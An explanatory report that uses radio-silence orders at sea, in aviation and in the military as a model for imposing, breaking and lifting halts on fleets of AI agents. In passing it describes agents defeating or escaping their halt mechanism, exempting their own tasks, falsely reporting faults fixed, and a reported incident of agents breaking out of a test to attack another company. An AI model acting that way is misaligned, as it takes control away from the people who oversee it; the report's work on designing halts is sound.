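# Radio silence orders as a model for halting fleets of AI agents

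## The basic terms of radio silence and AI agent fleets

Radio silence is a state in which a group of radio stations stops transmitting but keeps listening. Ships keep silent so that rescuers can hear a vessel in danger, and armed forces keep silent so that an enemy cannot find them. Both uses have short, exact procedures that specify who may silence a group of stations, when a station may transmit anyway, and who ends the silence.

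Companies that run AI agents face a similar problem. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans steps and carries them out through software tools, and a company may have hundreds running at once. If something goes wrong, someone may want to stop them all with one instruction (a halt order), let one finish an urgent task, and later allow the rest to resume.

### Why radio stations need silence

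An ordinary two-way voice radio cannot send and receive at the same time. Pressing the button to talk turns off the receiver. Everyone tuned to the frequency hears whoever is talking, but when two people talk at once, their messages are partly or wholly lost in what Flight International, an aviation magazine, calls "a squeal of garbled noise". The two senders may never find out, because their own receivers are off. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, tells pilots to listen before transmitting, because talking over someone else is futile and will probably jam the other listeners' receivers. A ship's crew asking about a berth can drown out a call for help without knowing that anyone had called.

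Stations that share a frequency therefore need rules for taking turns. A net is a group of stations that share a frequency and a procedure. The Combined Communications-Electronics Board's *Communication Instructions Radio Telegraph Procedure* (1983) defines a net for military use as an organisation of stations "capable of direct communication on a common frequency". The Board writes common radio rules for the armed forces of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. One station in the net, the control station, directs the traffic and enforces discipline. In a distress at sea there may be no standing net, and the control station is then the station that directs the incident. In both settings the control station may impose silence and lift it.

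Radio silence is stricter than ordinary control of a net. On a "free net", any station may call any other without asking permission. On a "directed net", a station must first ask the control station for permission, except for messages of the highest urgency. The Combined Communications-Electronics Board's *Communications Instructions Radiotelephone Procedures* (2016) treats every net as free until the control station announces otherwise. Under silence, a station cannot even ask for permission, because the request is itself a transmission. Any exceptions must be agreed beforehand or communicated through another channel.

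During a rescue, other stations go silent to avoid crowding out distress traffic, meaning all messages about the immediate help that a ship, aircraft or person in grave danger needs. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Radiotelephone Handbook* (2018) requires all stations that hear a distress call to immediately stop any transmission that might interfere, and to keep listening until they are satisfied that help is on its way. If a station still interferes, the control station can order it off the air with the set phrase SEELONCE MAYDAY. Distress traffic continues throughout the silence.

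Military silence instead aims to keep information from an enemy. The Combined Communications-Electronics Board tells radio users to assume that a potential enemy intercepts every transmission, on exercise as well as in war. Intercept receivers pick up weaker signals at longer range than standard sets do. Encryption hides the words, but an enemy can still study the flow of traffic and use direction finding, which locates a transmitter from the bearing of its signal. The only complete defence is to send nothing. Every transmission therefore carries a risk, however good the reason for it, whereas in a rescue a stray transmission does harm only if it interferes with the distress traffic.

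People halt AI agents because of what the agents are doing or might do next. Neither case matches this exactly, since agents do not generally drown each other out and nobody halts them to hide them. The military case is closer in that the forbidden act is itself the source of the danger, and each exception adds some risk back. The rescue at sea is closer in that the emergency comes without warning, among parties who may be strangers and have no common commander.

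### What an AI agent consists of

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal scholar's study of how law provides for stopping machines, defines an agentic AI system as one that can plan and carry out complex tasks autonomously, with limited human involvement. Unlike a chatbot, such a system has direct access to tools such as file systems, web browsers and outside services, so it can delete a file itself instead of only describing how to do it.

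"Agent" is a slightly misleading word, though, because it makes one thing out of two. There is the model, a trained neural network that takes in text and puts out text. And there is the ordinary software around it, often called the harness, which does everything else. Suppose that a shop gives an agent the task of refunding an order and telling the customer. The process runs roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the task, together with a description of the tools it may use.
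2. The model emits a request, in a set format, to call the refund tool with a certain order number and amount.
3. The harness reads the request and calls the payment service, using a credential, which is a password or digital key that lets an agent use an account or service.
4. The payment service's reply goes back to the model as more text, and the model emits its next request, this time for an email.
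5. The loop repeats until the model emits a final answer or something stops the harness.

The model does not move the money itself. Perez makes the same point about email, where a model asked to send a message "emits a request and nothing more", and whether the message is sent depends on the program that holds the account. Even output in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect until a program executes it. That program is conventional software, and conventional measures, such as revoking the credential, closing the account or cutting the connection, will stop it whatever the model outputs. Perez uses "program" to cover the software that drives the model, the connectors to its tools, and the services those connectors reach. A halt can therefore be applied in more than one place, and those places may have different owners.

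An order for radio silence goes to a human operator, who both decides what to send and operates the transmitter. In an AI agent, the model composes the message and the software sends it, so an order to stop can go to either. The model receives the order as more text, which it may or may not follow. If the order goes to the software, the model's response makes no difference. This gives people halting agents an advantage over a control station at sea, which cannot switch off another ship's transmitter.

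Where the harness runs also affects how an agent can be halted. Harnesses often run inside the same container (a sealed-off compartment of a computer) as the files they work on, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*. This puts the code the agent executes next to the credentials, and it means the run ends if the container stops. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells a hosted service called Managed Agents that separates the harness from the sandbox, the walled-off space where the code executes. The separation improves security but removes a crude off switch. Destroying the sandbox no longer guarantees the end of the run, because the harness runs elsewhere and may be able to open another sandbox, so anyone halting the agent has to stop the harness as well.

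Engineers can alter a harness without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle at once, so engineers added resets to the harness. A company could add a halt mechanism in the same way. The post also warns that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model cannot do, which become outdated as models improve. If a halt relied on such an assumption, engineers would need to recheck it with each new model.

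### Sub-agents and fleets

A harness may offer a tool that starts another agent. The first model emits a request containing a piece of the task, the software starts a new loop to work on that piece, and the result comes back to the first model as text. The new agent, called a sub-agent, may share the first agent's credentials or have its own, and it may start further sub-agents. The numbers grow quickly. If one agent starts four, and each of those starts four more, there are 21 agents in total.

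Stopping the first of these stops the other 20 only if someone wrote the software to pass a halt down the tree. It also depends on knowing which agents exist, and a list from a minute ago may already be wrong. Radio nets have a similar problem, so the Combined Communications-Electronics Board requires a station that joins a working net to report to the control station, which on an unencrypted net also checks that the newcomer is genuine. A new sub-agent does not report to anyone unless a programmer has arranged it.

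A fleet is many agents running at once, under one or more operators. Fleets are already large. Perez puts the number of agents at about 1,200 in the July 2026 test from which OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked the company Hugging Face.

A fleet can also belong to several companies at once. Typically, a model developer trains the model and serves it over the internet, a deploying company gives the agents their tasks and connects them to its accounts, and a cloud provider supplies the computers. This division varies by product. According to a talk on Managed Agents published by AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, the customer owns the product, the task and the context, while Anthropic runs the agent loop, the credentials and the hosting. In that arrangement, the developer controls much of what a deploying company otherwise would.

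The developer can refuse to answer calls to the model, the deploying company can close its own accounts to the agents, and the cloud provider can shut down machines. Perez concludes that each can stop only part of such a system, and that no single actor, public or private, has the authority to stop all of it. This is probably too strong as a general claim, because a developer that runs its own model on its own computers for its own purposes may control every means of stopping the agents, at least while they stay on those computers. The conclusion fits much better when a fleet has been assembled from several suppliers.

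### Impose, break, reimpose, lift

This report uses four terms throughout. Imposing a silence or halt means ordering stations to fall silent or agents to halt. Breaking it means that one party transmits or acts, with justification, while it stays in force for the rest. Reimposing it means returning to silence or halt after a break, without a new order. Lifting it means ending it for everyone it covered.

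Take five warships crossing a strait at night: Ash, Birch, Cedar, Elm and Oak. Ash is the control station. At 01:00 Ash imposes radio silence, under orders that allow a break only to report an enemy. At 02:30 a lookout on Cedar sights a submarine. Cedar sends one short report and Ash acknowledges it. Birch, Elm and Oak hear the exchange and stay silent, because a break by one station does not lift the silence for the others. Cedar then goes quiet again without being told to, as this squadron's orders require. At 05:00 Ash lifts the silence for all five. (Cedar's automatic return to silence follows a British Army rule. The distress procedure for ships at sea has no such rule.)

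Suppose a wholesaler runs five agents. One answers customers' email, one sets prices, one pays invoices and one reorders stock. The fifth is a sub-agent that the stock agent launched to compare suppliers. At 10:00 the pricing agent begins listing goods at a tenth of their cost. The manager does not know how far the fault extends and imposes a halt on all five agents, so their harnesses stop executing requests. At 10:20 the manager discovers that the payment agent had paid an invoice twice, and grants it a break to cancel the second payment before 10:45 and do nothing else. The other four agents stay halted. Once the cancellation goes through, the halt applies to the payment agent again without a further order. At 13:00, with the fault repaired, the manager lifts the halt.

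### What the comparison has to establish

Both stories were invented to match step for step, but they differ in the details. Birch heard Ash's order and Cedar's report directly, because everyone on a net hears everyone else, while the email agent could not tell that the payment agent had acted. Cedar's captain judged that the sighting met the conditions for a break, but the payment agent needed a manager to make that judgment. The sub-agent halted only if the wholesaler's software had kept track of it. A silent ship keeps sailing safely, whereas the halted pricing agent left its absurd prices on the website, where customers could keep buying until someone took them down.

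No published design for halting AI agents appears to be modelled on radio silence. Perez looks for precedents in escalators, chemical plants and railways, and finds railways closest to agentic AI because a stop must be communicated, validated and coordinated across a network. Perez also points out that a sufficiently capable agent, unlike any of these older systems, can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. A train resists stopping only through its momentum. Radio procedure was written for trained operators who mostly want it to work.

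The comparison is therefore an analogy, and each part of the radio procedure needs to be tested separately. A part does not carry over to fleets of agents if it depends on conditions they do not meet, such as a channel that everyone hears, a known list of members, a single control station and operators who obey.

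## How silence is imposed and ended during a distress at sea

Ships near a vessel in distress have no common commander, so the procedure for silencing them is the part of radio practice most similar to halting AI agents from several companies.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, publishes the procedure in its Radio Regulations, a treaty. The chapter on emergencies, ITU's *Distress and safety communications*, puts most of its rules on silence in Article 32. A conference in 2007 gave the chapter much of its present shape, and another revised it in 2023. The current edition took effect on 1 January 2025, as ITU (2024) announced. The 2023 changes, which the Dutch government prints in English in Tractatenblad's *Radioreglement 1979 (met bijlagen)*, deleted the telex versions of the signals but did not change the core rules on silence.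 Telex was already no longer used in the distress system, except to broadcast safety information, as Asia-Pacific countries noted in a proposal that ITU circulated.

### Silence before any order

A crew in trouble normally starts by lifting a cover on the radio and holding down a button, which sends a digital distress alert with the ship's identity and position. Under ITU's *Operational procedures for the use of digital selective-calling equipment* (2015), the alert goes out five times in a row on one frequency, then repeats after a random delay of 3½ to 4½ minutes until a station acknowledges it. The random delay makes calls less likely to collide or drown out an acknowledgement. On other ships, the alert sets off an alarm that the crew should not be able to disable and can reset only by hand. The crew in distress then calls by voice, usually on VHF channel 16, which ships monitor for emergencies.

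The duty in the Coast Guard's handbook to stop interfering transmissions at once begins when a station receives a distress alert or call. No. 32.4 places this duty on every such station, without anyone having to order it, and also requires the station to get ready for the messages that follow. No. 32.49 then bans transmissions on the frequencies in use for the distress by any station that knows of the distress traffic, is not taking part in it and is not in distress itself. The ban lasts until the station receives the message that ends it.

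This saves time, because the ship in trouble does not have to find someone with authority before the channel clears. But the ban covers only stations that know about the distress. A yacht crew that has just turned on the radio does not know, so it does not violate No. 32.49 by calling a marina. No. 31.4 reduces the problem by requiring stations to listen, where practicable, before they use a distress frequency for anything else. A crew can still listen during a pause, hear nothing and start talking.

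A fleet of agents could have a similar standing rule that each harness stops on a recognised signal of trouble, without waiting for the operator. Every harness would have to receive that signal and interpret it in the same way. Agents from different suppliers have no equivalent of channel 16, which ships use for this purpose.

### Who may impose silence and who controls the traffic

An order becomes necessary when somebody interferes anyway. ITU gives the power to impose silence to three parties in No. 32.46:

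- the rescue coordination centre that is coordinating the distress traffic, which is the shore office responsible for rescues in a region;
- the unit coordinating the search, usually a ship or aircraft at the scene;
- the coast station involved, meaning the shore radio station that is handling the calls.

Each may address the order to all stations or to a single one. In both cases the signal is SEELONCE MAYDAY, pronounced like the French *silence, m'aider*.

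The order adds little to anyone's legal duties, since the ban in No. 32.49 already applies to stations that know of the distress. Its main use is to inform stations that are unaware of it. Once the yacht's crew hears SEELONCE MAYDAY, they know of the distress and the ban applies to them too.

Article 32 gives the formal power to impose silence to the rescuers and does not list the ship in distress. But No. 30.2 lets a ship in distress use any means it has to attract attention, show its position and get help, so its captain would hardly be wrong to tell a yacht to leave the channel.

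American law contains both arrangements. Section 80.325 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Control of distress traffic*, gives control to the ship in distress or the station that sent the distress message, and lets the controlling station impose silence. Section 80.1125 follows Article 32 closely and puts the rescue coordination centre in charge. Section 80.325 dates from 1986 and still includes a Morse version of the silence order. It seems to come from a time when ships often had to manage a rescue among themselves.

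Control of distress traffic can also pass to another station. Under No. 32.45, the rescue coordination centre coordinates the traffic or appoints another station to do so, which is useful when the centre is out of VHF range and a coast station can hear everyone involved. Section 80.325 also lets the ship in distress delegate control, which a crew launching a liferaft will probably want to do. At the scene, the unit coordinating the search controls communications with assisting ships and chooses the frequency.

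Article 32 does not require anyone to announce a change of control. A bystander doesn't usually need to know, because the ban is the same whoever is in charge. An announcement would matter more in a fleet of agents, where software has to check whether the sender of an order is entitled to give it.

### An incident from alert to all-clear

In this invented incident, the fishing boat Marten starts to flood. The rescue coordination centre has appointed the coast station, Carrow Coastguard, to coordinate the distress traffic. An MMSI is the nine-digit number that identifies a ship's radio. The messages that control the channel follow a pattern taught by eGMDSS, a training site for marine radio operators. Voice calls are on channel 16 unless the log shows another channel.

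| Time (UTC) | Station | Transmission |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Marten | Digital distress alert giving identity, position and "flooding" |
| 14:02 | Carrow Coastguard | Digital acknowledgement, which stops the alert from repeating |
| 14:03 | Marten | MAYDAY, MAYDAY, MAYDAY. THIS IS Marten, Marten, Marten, call sign 1MTN, MMSI 299000417. MAYDAY Marten, 1MTN, 299000417. Position 50 degrees 05 minutes north, 004 degrees 50 minutes west. Flooding. Require immediate assistance. Four persons on board. OVER. |
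| 14:04 | Carrow Coastguard | MAYDAY. Marten, 1MTN. THIS IS Carrow Coastguard, 1CRW. RECEIVED MAYDAY. |
| 14:06 | Tolland, a cargo ship | MAYDAY. Marten, 1MTN. THIS IS Tolland, 1TLD. RECEIVED MAYDAY. I can reach you in 25 minutes. OVER. |
| 14:09 | Silver Wren, a yacht | Carrow Marina, Carrow Marina, this is Silver Wren. Have you a berth for tonight? |
| 14:09 | Carrow Coastguard | MAYDAY. Silver Wren, Silver Wren, Silver Wren. THIS IS Carrow Coastguard. SEELONCE MAYDAY. OUT. |
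| 14:13 | Two unidentified boats | A chat about fishing, on top of a report from Marten |
| 14:14 | Carrow Coastguard | MAYDAY. ALL STATIONS, ALL STATIONS, ALL STATIONS. THIS IS Carrow Coastguard, Carrow Coastguard, Carrow Coastguard. Time 1414 UTC. Marten, 1MTN, 299000417. SEELONCE MAYDAY. OUT. |
| 14:20, channel 80 | Silver Wren | Carrow Marina, this is Silver Wren. Have you a berth for tonight? |
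| 14:32 | Tolland | MAYDAY. Carrow Coastguard, THIS IS Tolland. I have all four persons from Marten on board. No injuries. OVER. |
| 14:40 | Carrow Coastguard | MAYDAY. ALL STATIONS, ALL STATIONS, ALL STATIONS. THIS IS Carrow Coastguard, Carrow Coastguard, Carrow Coastguard, 1CRW. Time 1440 UTC. 299000417, Marten, 1MTN. SEELONCE FEENEE. |

Tolland waited before answering because, under No. 32.29, ships within reach of a coast station should let the station acknowledge first. If nobody had acknowledged Marten's voice call within five minutes, Tolland would have had to acknowledge it and relay it to shore. Normally only a coast station acknowledges digitally, because a digital acknowledgement stops the alert from repeating. If a ship sent one too early, the rescue authorities could learn of the emergency later.

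No boat acknowledged the order at 14:14, and Article 32 doesn't require them to. Carrow Coastguard has no list of the boats in range and cannot confirm that they all heard the order. It can only listen, and repeat the order if a boat transmits again. This works because the station that gave the order can hear violations on channel 16.

The message at 14:40 ends the silence for everyone. Under No. 32.51, the station controlling the rescue must originate it once distress traffic has ceased, and it goes out on the frequencies that carried the traffic. In the 2023 wording that Tractatenblad prints, the message should contain, in order:

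1. the distress signal MAYDAY;
2. the words ALL STATIONS, three times;
3. the words THIS IS;
4. the sender's name, three times;
5. the sender's call sign or other identification;
6. the "time of handing in", an old telegraph term for the moment when the author of a message gives it to the operator;
7. the name and call sign of the ship that was in distress, preceded by its MMSI if the first alert was digital;
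8. the words SEELONCE FEENEE, pronounced like the French *silence fini*.

The American version in section 80.1125 includes the time the distress ended instead of the time of handing in, which the ITU version uses, and it leaves out the MMSI. Both versions name the ship so that listeners can tell which emergency is over when two overlap.

Three parties may impose silence, but only the station controlling the rescue may end it. A ship that misses the SEELONCE FEENEE message remains under the ban, because No. 32.49 applies until the ship receives it. Software for halting agents could easily copy this by keeping agents halted until they receive a message ending the halt.

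### What ships may still transmit

The silence does not apply to every station. If a second ship starts to sink during the rescue of Marten, it may call on channel 16 immediately, because No. 32.49 exempts any station in distress and No. 30.2 lets such a station use any means it has. Ships taking part in the rescue, such as Tolland, are also exempt. In exceptional circumstances, No. 30.3 lets search ships, aircraft and land stations use any means available to help.

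Ordinary business may continue on other frequencies. The rule is No. 32.50, which lets a station resume normal service while it follows the distress traffic, on three conditions:

- the distress traffic is well established;
- the station stays off the frequencies that carry it;
- the station does not interfere with it in any other way.

Silver Wren's second call met these conditions if the yacht kept another receiver on channel 16. By 14:20 the rescue was well under way, and channel 80 carried none of the distress traffic.

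Each crew applies these exceptions itself, without case-by-case approval, by judging whether it is in distress, whether it is part of the rescue and whether its call would interfere. Article 32 needs no rule for returning to silence after a break, because the ban applies whenever a ship is neither in distress nor helping.

Trusting crews with this judgment is reasonable because they can hear the rescue and generally want it to succeed. It is harder to justify for agents. A company may halt its agents because it no longer trusts their judgment, and an agent that could exempt its own task as urgent would be using that same judgment to escape the halt. The exemption for other frequencies applies better to agents. For example, a company could stop its agents from using the payment system but let them keep answering email, as long as it knew that the fault was confined to payments.

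### The status of SEELONCE DISTRESS and PRUDONCE

Some radio courses still teach two more signals, neither of which appears in Article 32. According to the eGMDSS training page, any vessel may order SEELONCE DISTRESS when another vessel interferes with distress traffic. The responding authority uses PRUDONCE to permit restricted working on the distress frequency when the first problems are under control but the distress is likely to go on for some time.

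The evidence suggests that both signals left the international rules in 2007. That August, ITU's *European Common Proposals for the Work of the Conference* (2007) proposed deleting Appendix 13 of the Radio Regulations, which contained the procedures of the older distress system, and moving the parts that ships still needed into the main chapter. Appendix 13 probably contained the two signals. The conference then adopted a resolution for vessels that had not yet joined the modern system, ITU's *Distress and safety radiotelephony procedures for 2 182 kHz* (2007). It refers those vessels to Article 32 for the rules on silence instead of preserving the old signals for them, and so does its current version (2023).

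As of April 2025, section 80.325 of the American rules still let any station near the vessel in distress impose silence if this was essential, using the word SEELONCE, then DISTRESS and its own call sign. Only the ship in distress and the station in control could use SEELONCE MAYDAY. Mariners may hear both SEELONCE DISTRESS and PRUDONCE, but SEELONCE DISTRESS has a legal basis only in national rules such as the American one, and PRUDONCE has none in the ITU's rules or in American sections 80.325 and 80.1125.

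Dropping SEELONCE DISTRESS changed little, because anyone who hears a distress call must clear the channel whether or not a nearby station tells them to. PRUDONCE allowed some ordinary traffic back onto the distress frequency while the emergency continued. Under the present rules, a ship with ordinary traffic to send during a long search has to use another channel. A company that has halted a fleet of AI agents could well want an intermediate stage like PRUDONCE.

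### False alerts

Listeners stop transmitting without first checking that a distress call is genuine. This makes the procedure fast, but a hoax or an accidental alert can also silence a channel and start a rescue. The maritime rules deal with false alerts mostly after they have been sent, whereas armed forces have ways to authenticate an order.

Under No. 32.10A, an alert is false if a station sent it without any indication that a vessel or person was in distress and needed immediate help. An administration (the ITU's word for a national authority) that receives a false alert must report it as an infringement if any of the following applies:

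- the sender transmitted it on purpose;
- the sender failed to cancel it properly;
- nobody could verify it, because the ship was not keeping its radio watch or did not answer the rescue authority;
- the sender repeated it;
- the sender used a false identity.

Administrations that receive such a report must take steps to stop it happening again. But they should normally take no action against a ship or mariner for reporting and cancelling a false alert. The 2023 revision kept this protection and updated only a reference to another resolution.

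To cancel a distress alert, the crew first stops the radio from repeating it, then sends a digital cancellation if the equipment can send one. They always make a voice call as well, on the associated distress frequency. The call consists of ALL STATIONS three times, THIS IS, the ship's name three times, its call sign and MMSI, and a request to cancel the distress alert sent at a stated time. They then keep listening on that band and answer any questions.

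The rules thus treat an honest mistake leniently and reserve reports for deliberate abuse, repetition and failure to correct a false alarm. This is sensible, because a mariner who feared punishment might switch off the radio and say nothing while rescuers kept searching for a ship that was never in trouble. Staff who can halt a fleet of agents would need similar protection, or they might hesitate when a halt is necessary. But leniency would not stop an attacker who wants to halt the fleet, and a company could not rely on reporting the attacker afterwards.

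### The stricter version in aviation

The equivalent order in aviation is STOP TRANSMITTING, together with the word MAYDAY. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.14095 Distress and urgency radiotelephony communication procedures* reserves the order for the aircraft in distress and the air traffic services unit (such as a control tower) controlling the distress traffic. Unlike Article 32, the aviation rule formally gives this power to the party in danger. Aviation has no counterpart to SEELONCE DISTRESS for bystanders to use.

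Control is also assigned more explicitly. The unit the aircraft calls, or the first to acknowledge the call, must either take control of communications or clearly transfer it to another unit and tell the aircraft it has done so.

As at sea, the duty to be silent does not depend on an order. Aircraft and ground units that know of the distress may not transmit on the frequency unless one of four exceptions applies:

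- the distress is over, or its traffic has ended;
- all the distress traffic has moved to other frequencies;
- the controlling unit gives permission;
- the aircraft or unit has to help.

Article 32 has no equivalent to permission from the controlling unit, which lets one aircraft speak while the rest stay silent. Aviation probably needs this because other aircraft on the frequency cannot stop where they are, and one may need a landing clearance within minutes. Of the civilian radio rules described here, this is the closest to the permit that the wholesaler's manager gave the payment agent, because someone other than the party that wants to act makes the decision.

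Ending the silence takes more steps for an aircraft in distress than for a ship. The aircraft first transmits a message cancelling the distress. Only the controlling unit may then issue a message with the words DISTRESS TRAFFIC ENDED, and only after the competent authority has authorised it. At sea, the station controlling the rescue can end the silence without a cancellation from the ship or permission from a higher authority.

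Read literally, the aviation rule allows the closing message only after the aircraft cancels its own distress, which a crashed aircraft cannot do. Controllers presumably work around this in practice. A halt on agents should not depend on a similar cancellation from the agent that caused it, because that agent might be unable to report that the fault was fixed, or might report it falsely.

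## How armed forces impose, break and lift radio silence

Unlike rescue services, armed forces demand proof that an order for silence is genuine, because an enemy may send false orders on the net.

An enemy that locates a transmitter can act quickly. *A Lesson from Radio Silence*, published by Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF), describes how rocket fire destroyed a Ukrainian mechanised column of more than 100 vehicles within three minutes in 2014. Russian forces were suspected of using intercepted signals to find it. In 2017, a British infantry officer recalled that his unit had trained under radio silence because of this kind of threat.

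The fullest public rules on radio silence are in ACP 125(G), the Combined Communications-Electronics Board's 2016 manual on voice radio. It followed the board's *Communication Instructions Radiotelephone Procedure* (2001) and still appears to be the current edition. Allied units must follow its procedure without variation on the voice nets they share.

### Electronic, radio and emergency silence

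Radio silence is the strictest form of emission control. Under an emission control plan, commanders can first shorten transmissions, reduce power, restrict frequencies or ban antennas that radiate towards enemy receivers. If that is not enough, operations staff can direct some or all stations to go silent for a phase of a battle. ACP 125(G) distinguishes three kinds of silence, which differ mainly in how much the station operators know beforehand.

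Electronic silence is the most thoroughly planned form of radio silence. The term usually covers radios, radar and other equipment that radiates. Commanders issue the order in advance by secure means, and nobody may start the silence by radio, even with a codeword. The order must state who may break or lift the silence, in what circumstances and how. It has to be complete because operators cannot use their radios to ask about anything it leaves out.

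Radio silence applies to a net, and the control station may impose or lift it on any net for which it is responsible. The instructions normally go out beforehand by secure means, but the signal to start can go over the air, disguised as a nickname. A nickname is a pair of unrelated words, neither a colour, to which communications staff have given a meaning. In the manual's example, the control station transmits PAPER DOLL to its net. Each subordinate station repeats the words in turn to show that it understands them, and the control station then repeats them to finish.

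Imposing radio silence on the manual's sample net, which has six subordinate stations, takes eight transmissions. An eavesdropper learns that something is about to happen but not what, because the net uses the same exchange to close down or change frequency. The transmissions expose the net, but they let the control station know that every station has received the order.

Emergency silence is for when there is no time for this. Only "competent authority" may impose or lift it. The rules on emergency silence don't define that phrase, but the control station sends the order in all the examples. The operator says SILENCE three or more times and sends the whole message twice, and stations must not reply. One transmission replaces eight, but the control station gets no acknowledgement, and on these nets a message doesn't normally count as delivered without one. Listening afterwards doesn't help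 much either, because a station that obeyed, a station that missed the order but had nothing to send, and a station with a dead battery all sound the same.

Operators also use the threefold repetition to clear the net for a single urgent message. Anyone with a message of the highest urgency, called FLASH, can say FLASH three times, and the rest of the net must keep quiet until the message has gone through. This pause ends by itself, whereas emergency silence lasts until someone lifts it.

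### An emergency order, part by part

Suppose Ash, the control station of the five warships in the strait, has to silence one frequency at 01:30. The manual forbids operators to send ships' names in plain language, so Ash uses the call sign MASON, and the squadron as a whole has the call sign LANTERN. "Charlie Seven Four" is an agreed label for the frequency. The order, with invented details, is as follows.

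| Part | Words | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | LANTERN – THIS IS MASON | Directs the order to the whole squadron. Calling particular ships instead would silence only those ships. |
| Order | SILENCE SILENCE SILENCE | Stop transmitting immediately and stay silent until the silence is lifted. |
| Scope | Charlie Seven Four | Limits the order to one frequency. With no scope given, it covers the net that carries it; "all nets" covers every net. |
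| Time | TIME Zero One Three Zero Zulu | Dates the order in Greenwich Mean Time, which helps to expose an old recording. |
| Authentication | AUTHENTICATION IS Kilo Papa | Shows that the sender holds the codes currently in force. |
| Repetition | I SAY AGAIN, then everything above once more, then OUT | Gives a second chance to anyone who missed part of it. OUT means that no reply is wanted. |

Operators often authenticate by challenge and reply, in which one station demands proof and the other works out the correct response from a table that both hold. A station that must not reply cannot issue a challenge, so the sender has to include the proof in the message, which the manual calls self-authentication. Stations need this only on unencrypted nets. On an encrypted net, having the right key is generally proof enough, unless the enemy has captured a station intact.

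Without the authentication, an enemy could persuade every operator on a net to stop talking with one convincing imitation of the control station, whereas jamming the net would take power and reveal the jammer. The enemy could also use recordings instead of a good mimic. The manual warns that genuine allied transmissions, recorded and played back later or on another net, can cause confusion and endanger troops.

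Using a label for the frequency is another precaution, because operators may never send uncoded frequencies over an unencrypted radio. However, one of the manual's examples names 134.25 MHz in a message with authentication, which implies an unencrypted net. Perhaps the editors wanted to show the format and overlooked the rule.

Other services use simpler versions. The U.S. Coast Guard instructs its control stations to say ALL STATIONS, their own call sign and SILENCE three times each, name the frequency, and then repeat the whole message. They use the English word SILENCE rather than SEELONCE, which is used for distress at sea. The sample message contains no time or authentication, though the Coast Guard tells its operators to use secure means whenever possible. The sample order in a U.S. Navy self-study course includes a time but no authentication or repetition, though the course requires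 authentication wherever a system for it is in effect.

### Passing the order to other nets

A ship or headquarters often belongs to two radio nets at once, as an ordinary member of a higher net and the control station of a lower one. These stations have to relay an order to silence all nets, because members of the lower nets are not tuned to the frequency it was first sent on.

In the manual's example, the order for all nets contains the codeword BODYGUARD, whose meaning is agreed in advance, instead of a time and authentication. Every subordinate control station must then repeat the order on its own net, using either a different codeword or transmission authentication.

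The manual doesn't explain why the word has to change. The most likely reason is that a codeword is safe to use only once. Its meaning is secret, but operators say the word itself in the clear, so an enemy who is listening learns it. Suppose one subordinate control station was off the air and never passed the order down, so its net has not heard BODYGUARD. If the same word were valid there, an enemy could silence that net the next day by playing back a recording, and its operators would have no reason to be suspicious. With a separate word for each net, the recording is useless on every other net, and operators on the original net know that the word has already been used.

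A shared word would also let an eavesdropper who heard BODYGUARD on five frequencies within a minute conclude that the five nets came under one command. The allied call sign system exists largely to hide that kind of information by making all nets sound alike to outsiders.

Passing the order down takes time, so the lower nets go silent later than the upper one. If a subordinate control station misses the order, its whole net keeps transmitting. Taken literally, an order to cease all transmissions on all nets immediately would forbid a subordinate control station to pass it on, so the duty to repeat the order amounts to an exception for one last transmission. An AI agent with sub-agents would need a similar exception if the halt had to pass through it, or it might stop before telling them.

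### How one station breaks the silence

Cedar's submarine report on the squadron's first night in the strait followed the pattern in ACP 125(G). In that pattern, a station that has "authority and reason, within the conditions ordered", to break radio silence calls the control station and sends a sighting report with the time and its authentication. The control station answers with its own call sign, ROGER and OUT, and the rest of the net stays silent.

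The quoted phrase contains more than one test. Authority depends on which stations the orders allow to transmit, and reason depends on what has happened. The conditions might concern anything else the commander cared about, such as a type of target or a sea area. Under a strict reading, a ship with permission only to report submarines may not radio a report of a minefield, however useful it would be. Its captain would have to use a signal lamp or send a boat. In practice, captains would probably find a way to justify the call. The manual does tell operators to use common sense and training where a procedure doesn't cover the situation, but this doesn't allow them to exceed orders they find too narrow.

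Commanders mostly decide before radio silence begins when a station may break it, and the station on the spot decides only whether the situation meets those conditions. This division is sensible when nobody can ask for permission, but it relies on the commander having foreseen the emergencies that arise.

Breaking radio silence takes more than one transmission. The station's report ends with OVER, which means a reply is expected, so the control station has to transmit too, and it may be the most valuable target on the net. The manual still shows the control station acknowledging the report. Otherwise the first station would not know whether to send the report again, and repeating it would expose that station for longer than the ROGER exposes the control station. Both stations can keep their transmissions short. Any transmission should last no more than 20 seconds, and the control station's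 reply leaves out the call sign of the station it is answering.

Sighting reports need authentication for a different reason than the order for silence does. An enemy who could fake a sighting might send the squadron the wrong way, or trick the control station into answering and revealing its position. Anyone who calls a station under silence must also authenticate.

### The British Army's automatic return to silence

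The allied manual is less explicit about the station that broke the silence than about the rest of the net. That station is presumably still bound by the silence, since nobody has lifted it, but its operator has to infer this.

Under British Army procedure, a station with justifiable cause may transmit during radio silence, and other stations may send any necessary replies. Silence then resumes automatically, as it did for Cedar.

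Because silence resumes automatically after a break, the control station doesn't have to send an order that an enemy could intercept and that would need authentication on an unencrypted net. Silence also resumes when the control station can't give the order, perhaps because the event that caused the break has put it out of action. Operators who hear two stations talk know that ordinary traffic is still not allowed.

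The rule's weak point is the word "necessary". If Cedar reports its submarine and Ash misses the bearing, Ash's request for a repeat is surely a necessary reply, and so is Cedar's answer. If Ash then asks Elm how much fuel it has, in case Elm must join the hunt, the question may be useful, but it is not a reply to Cedar. The rule sets no time or message limit, so the return to silence depends on operators agreeing that the exchange has finished. Trained signallers on one net can probably judge this by listening. The payment agent's permit was much stricter, since it allowed only one action, before 10:45.

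The British rule is less well documented than the allied ones. Secondary sources describe it, but the Army does not seem to have put a manual containing it online. The National Archives catalogue lists *Signal training (all arms)*, a 1961 pamphlet on voice procedure that visitors can read at Kew but not on the internet. The pamphlet cannot be the source of the rule as it is now described, because the breaking station must encode its message in BATCO, a paper-based battle code that the Army introduced in the early 1980s. Encrypted radios had made BATCO largely obsolete by 2010, so current practice may well differ in detail.

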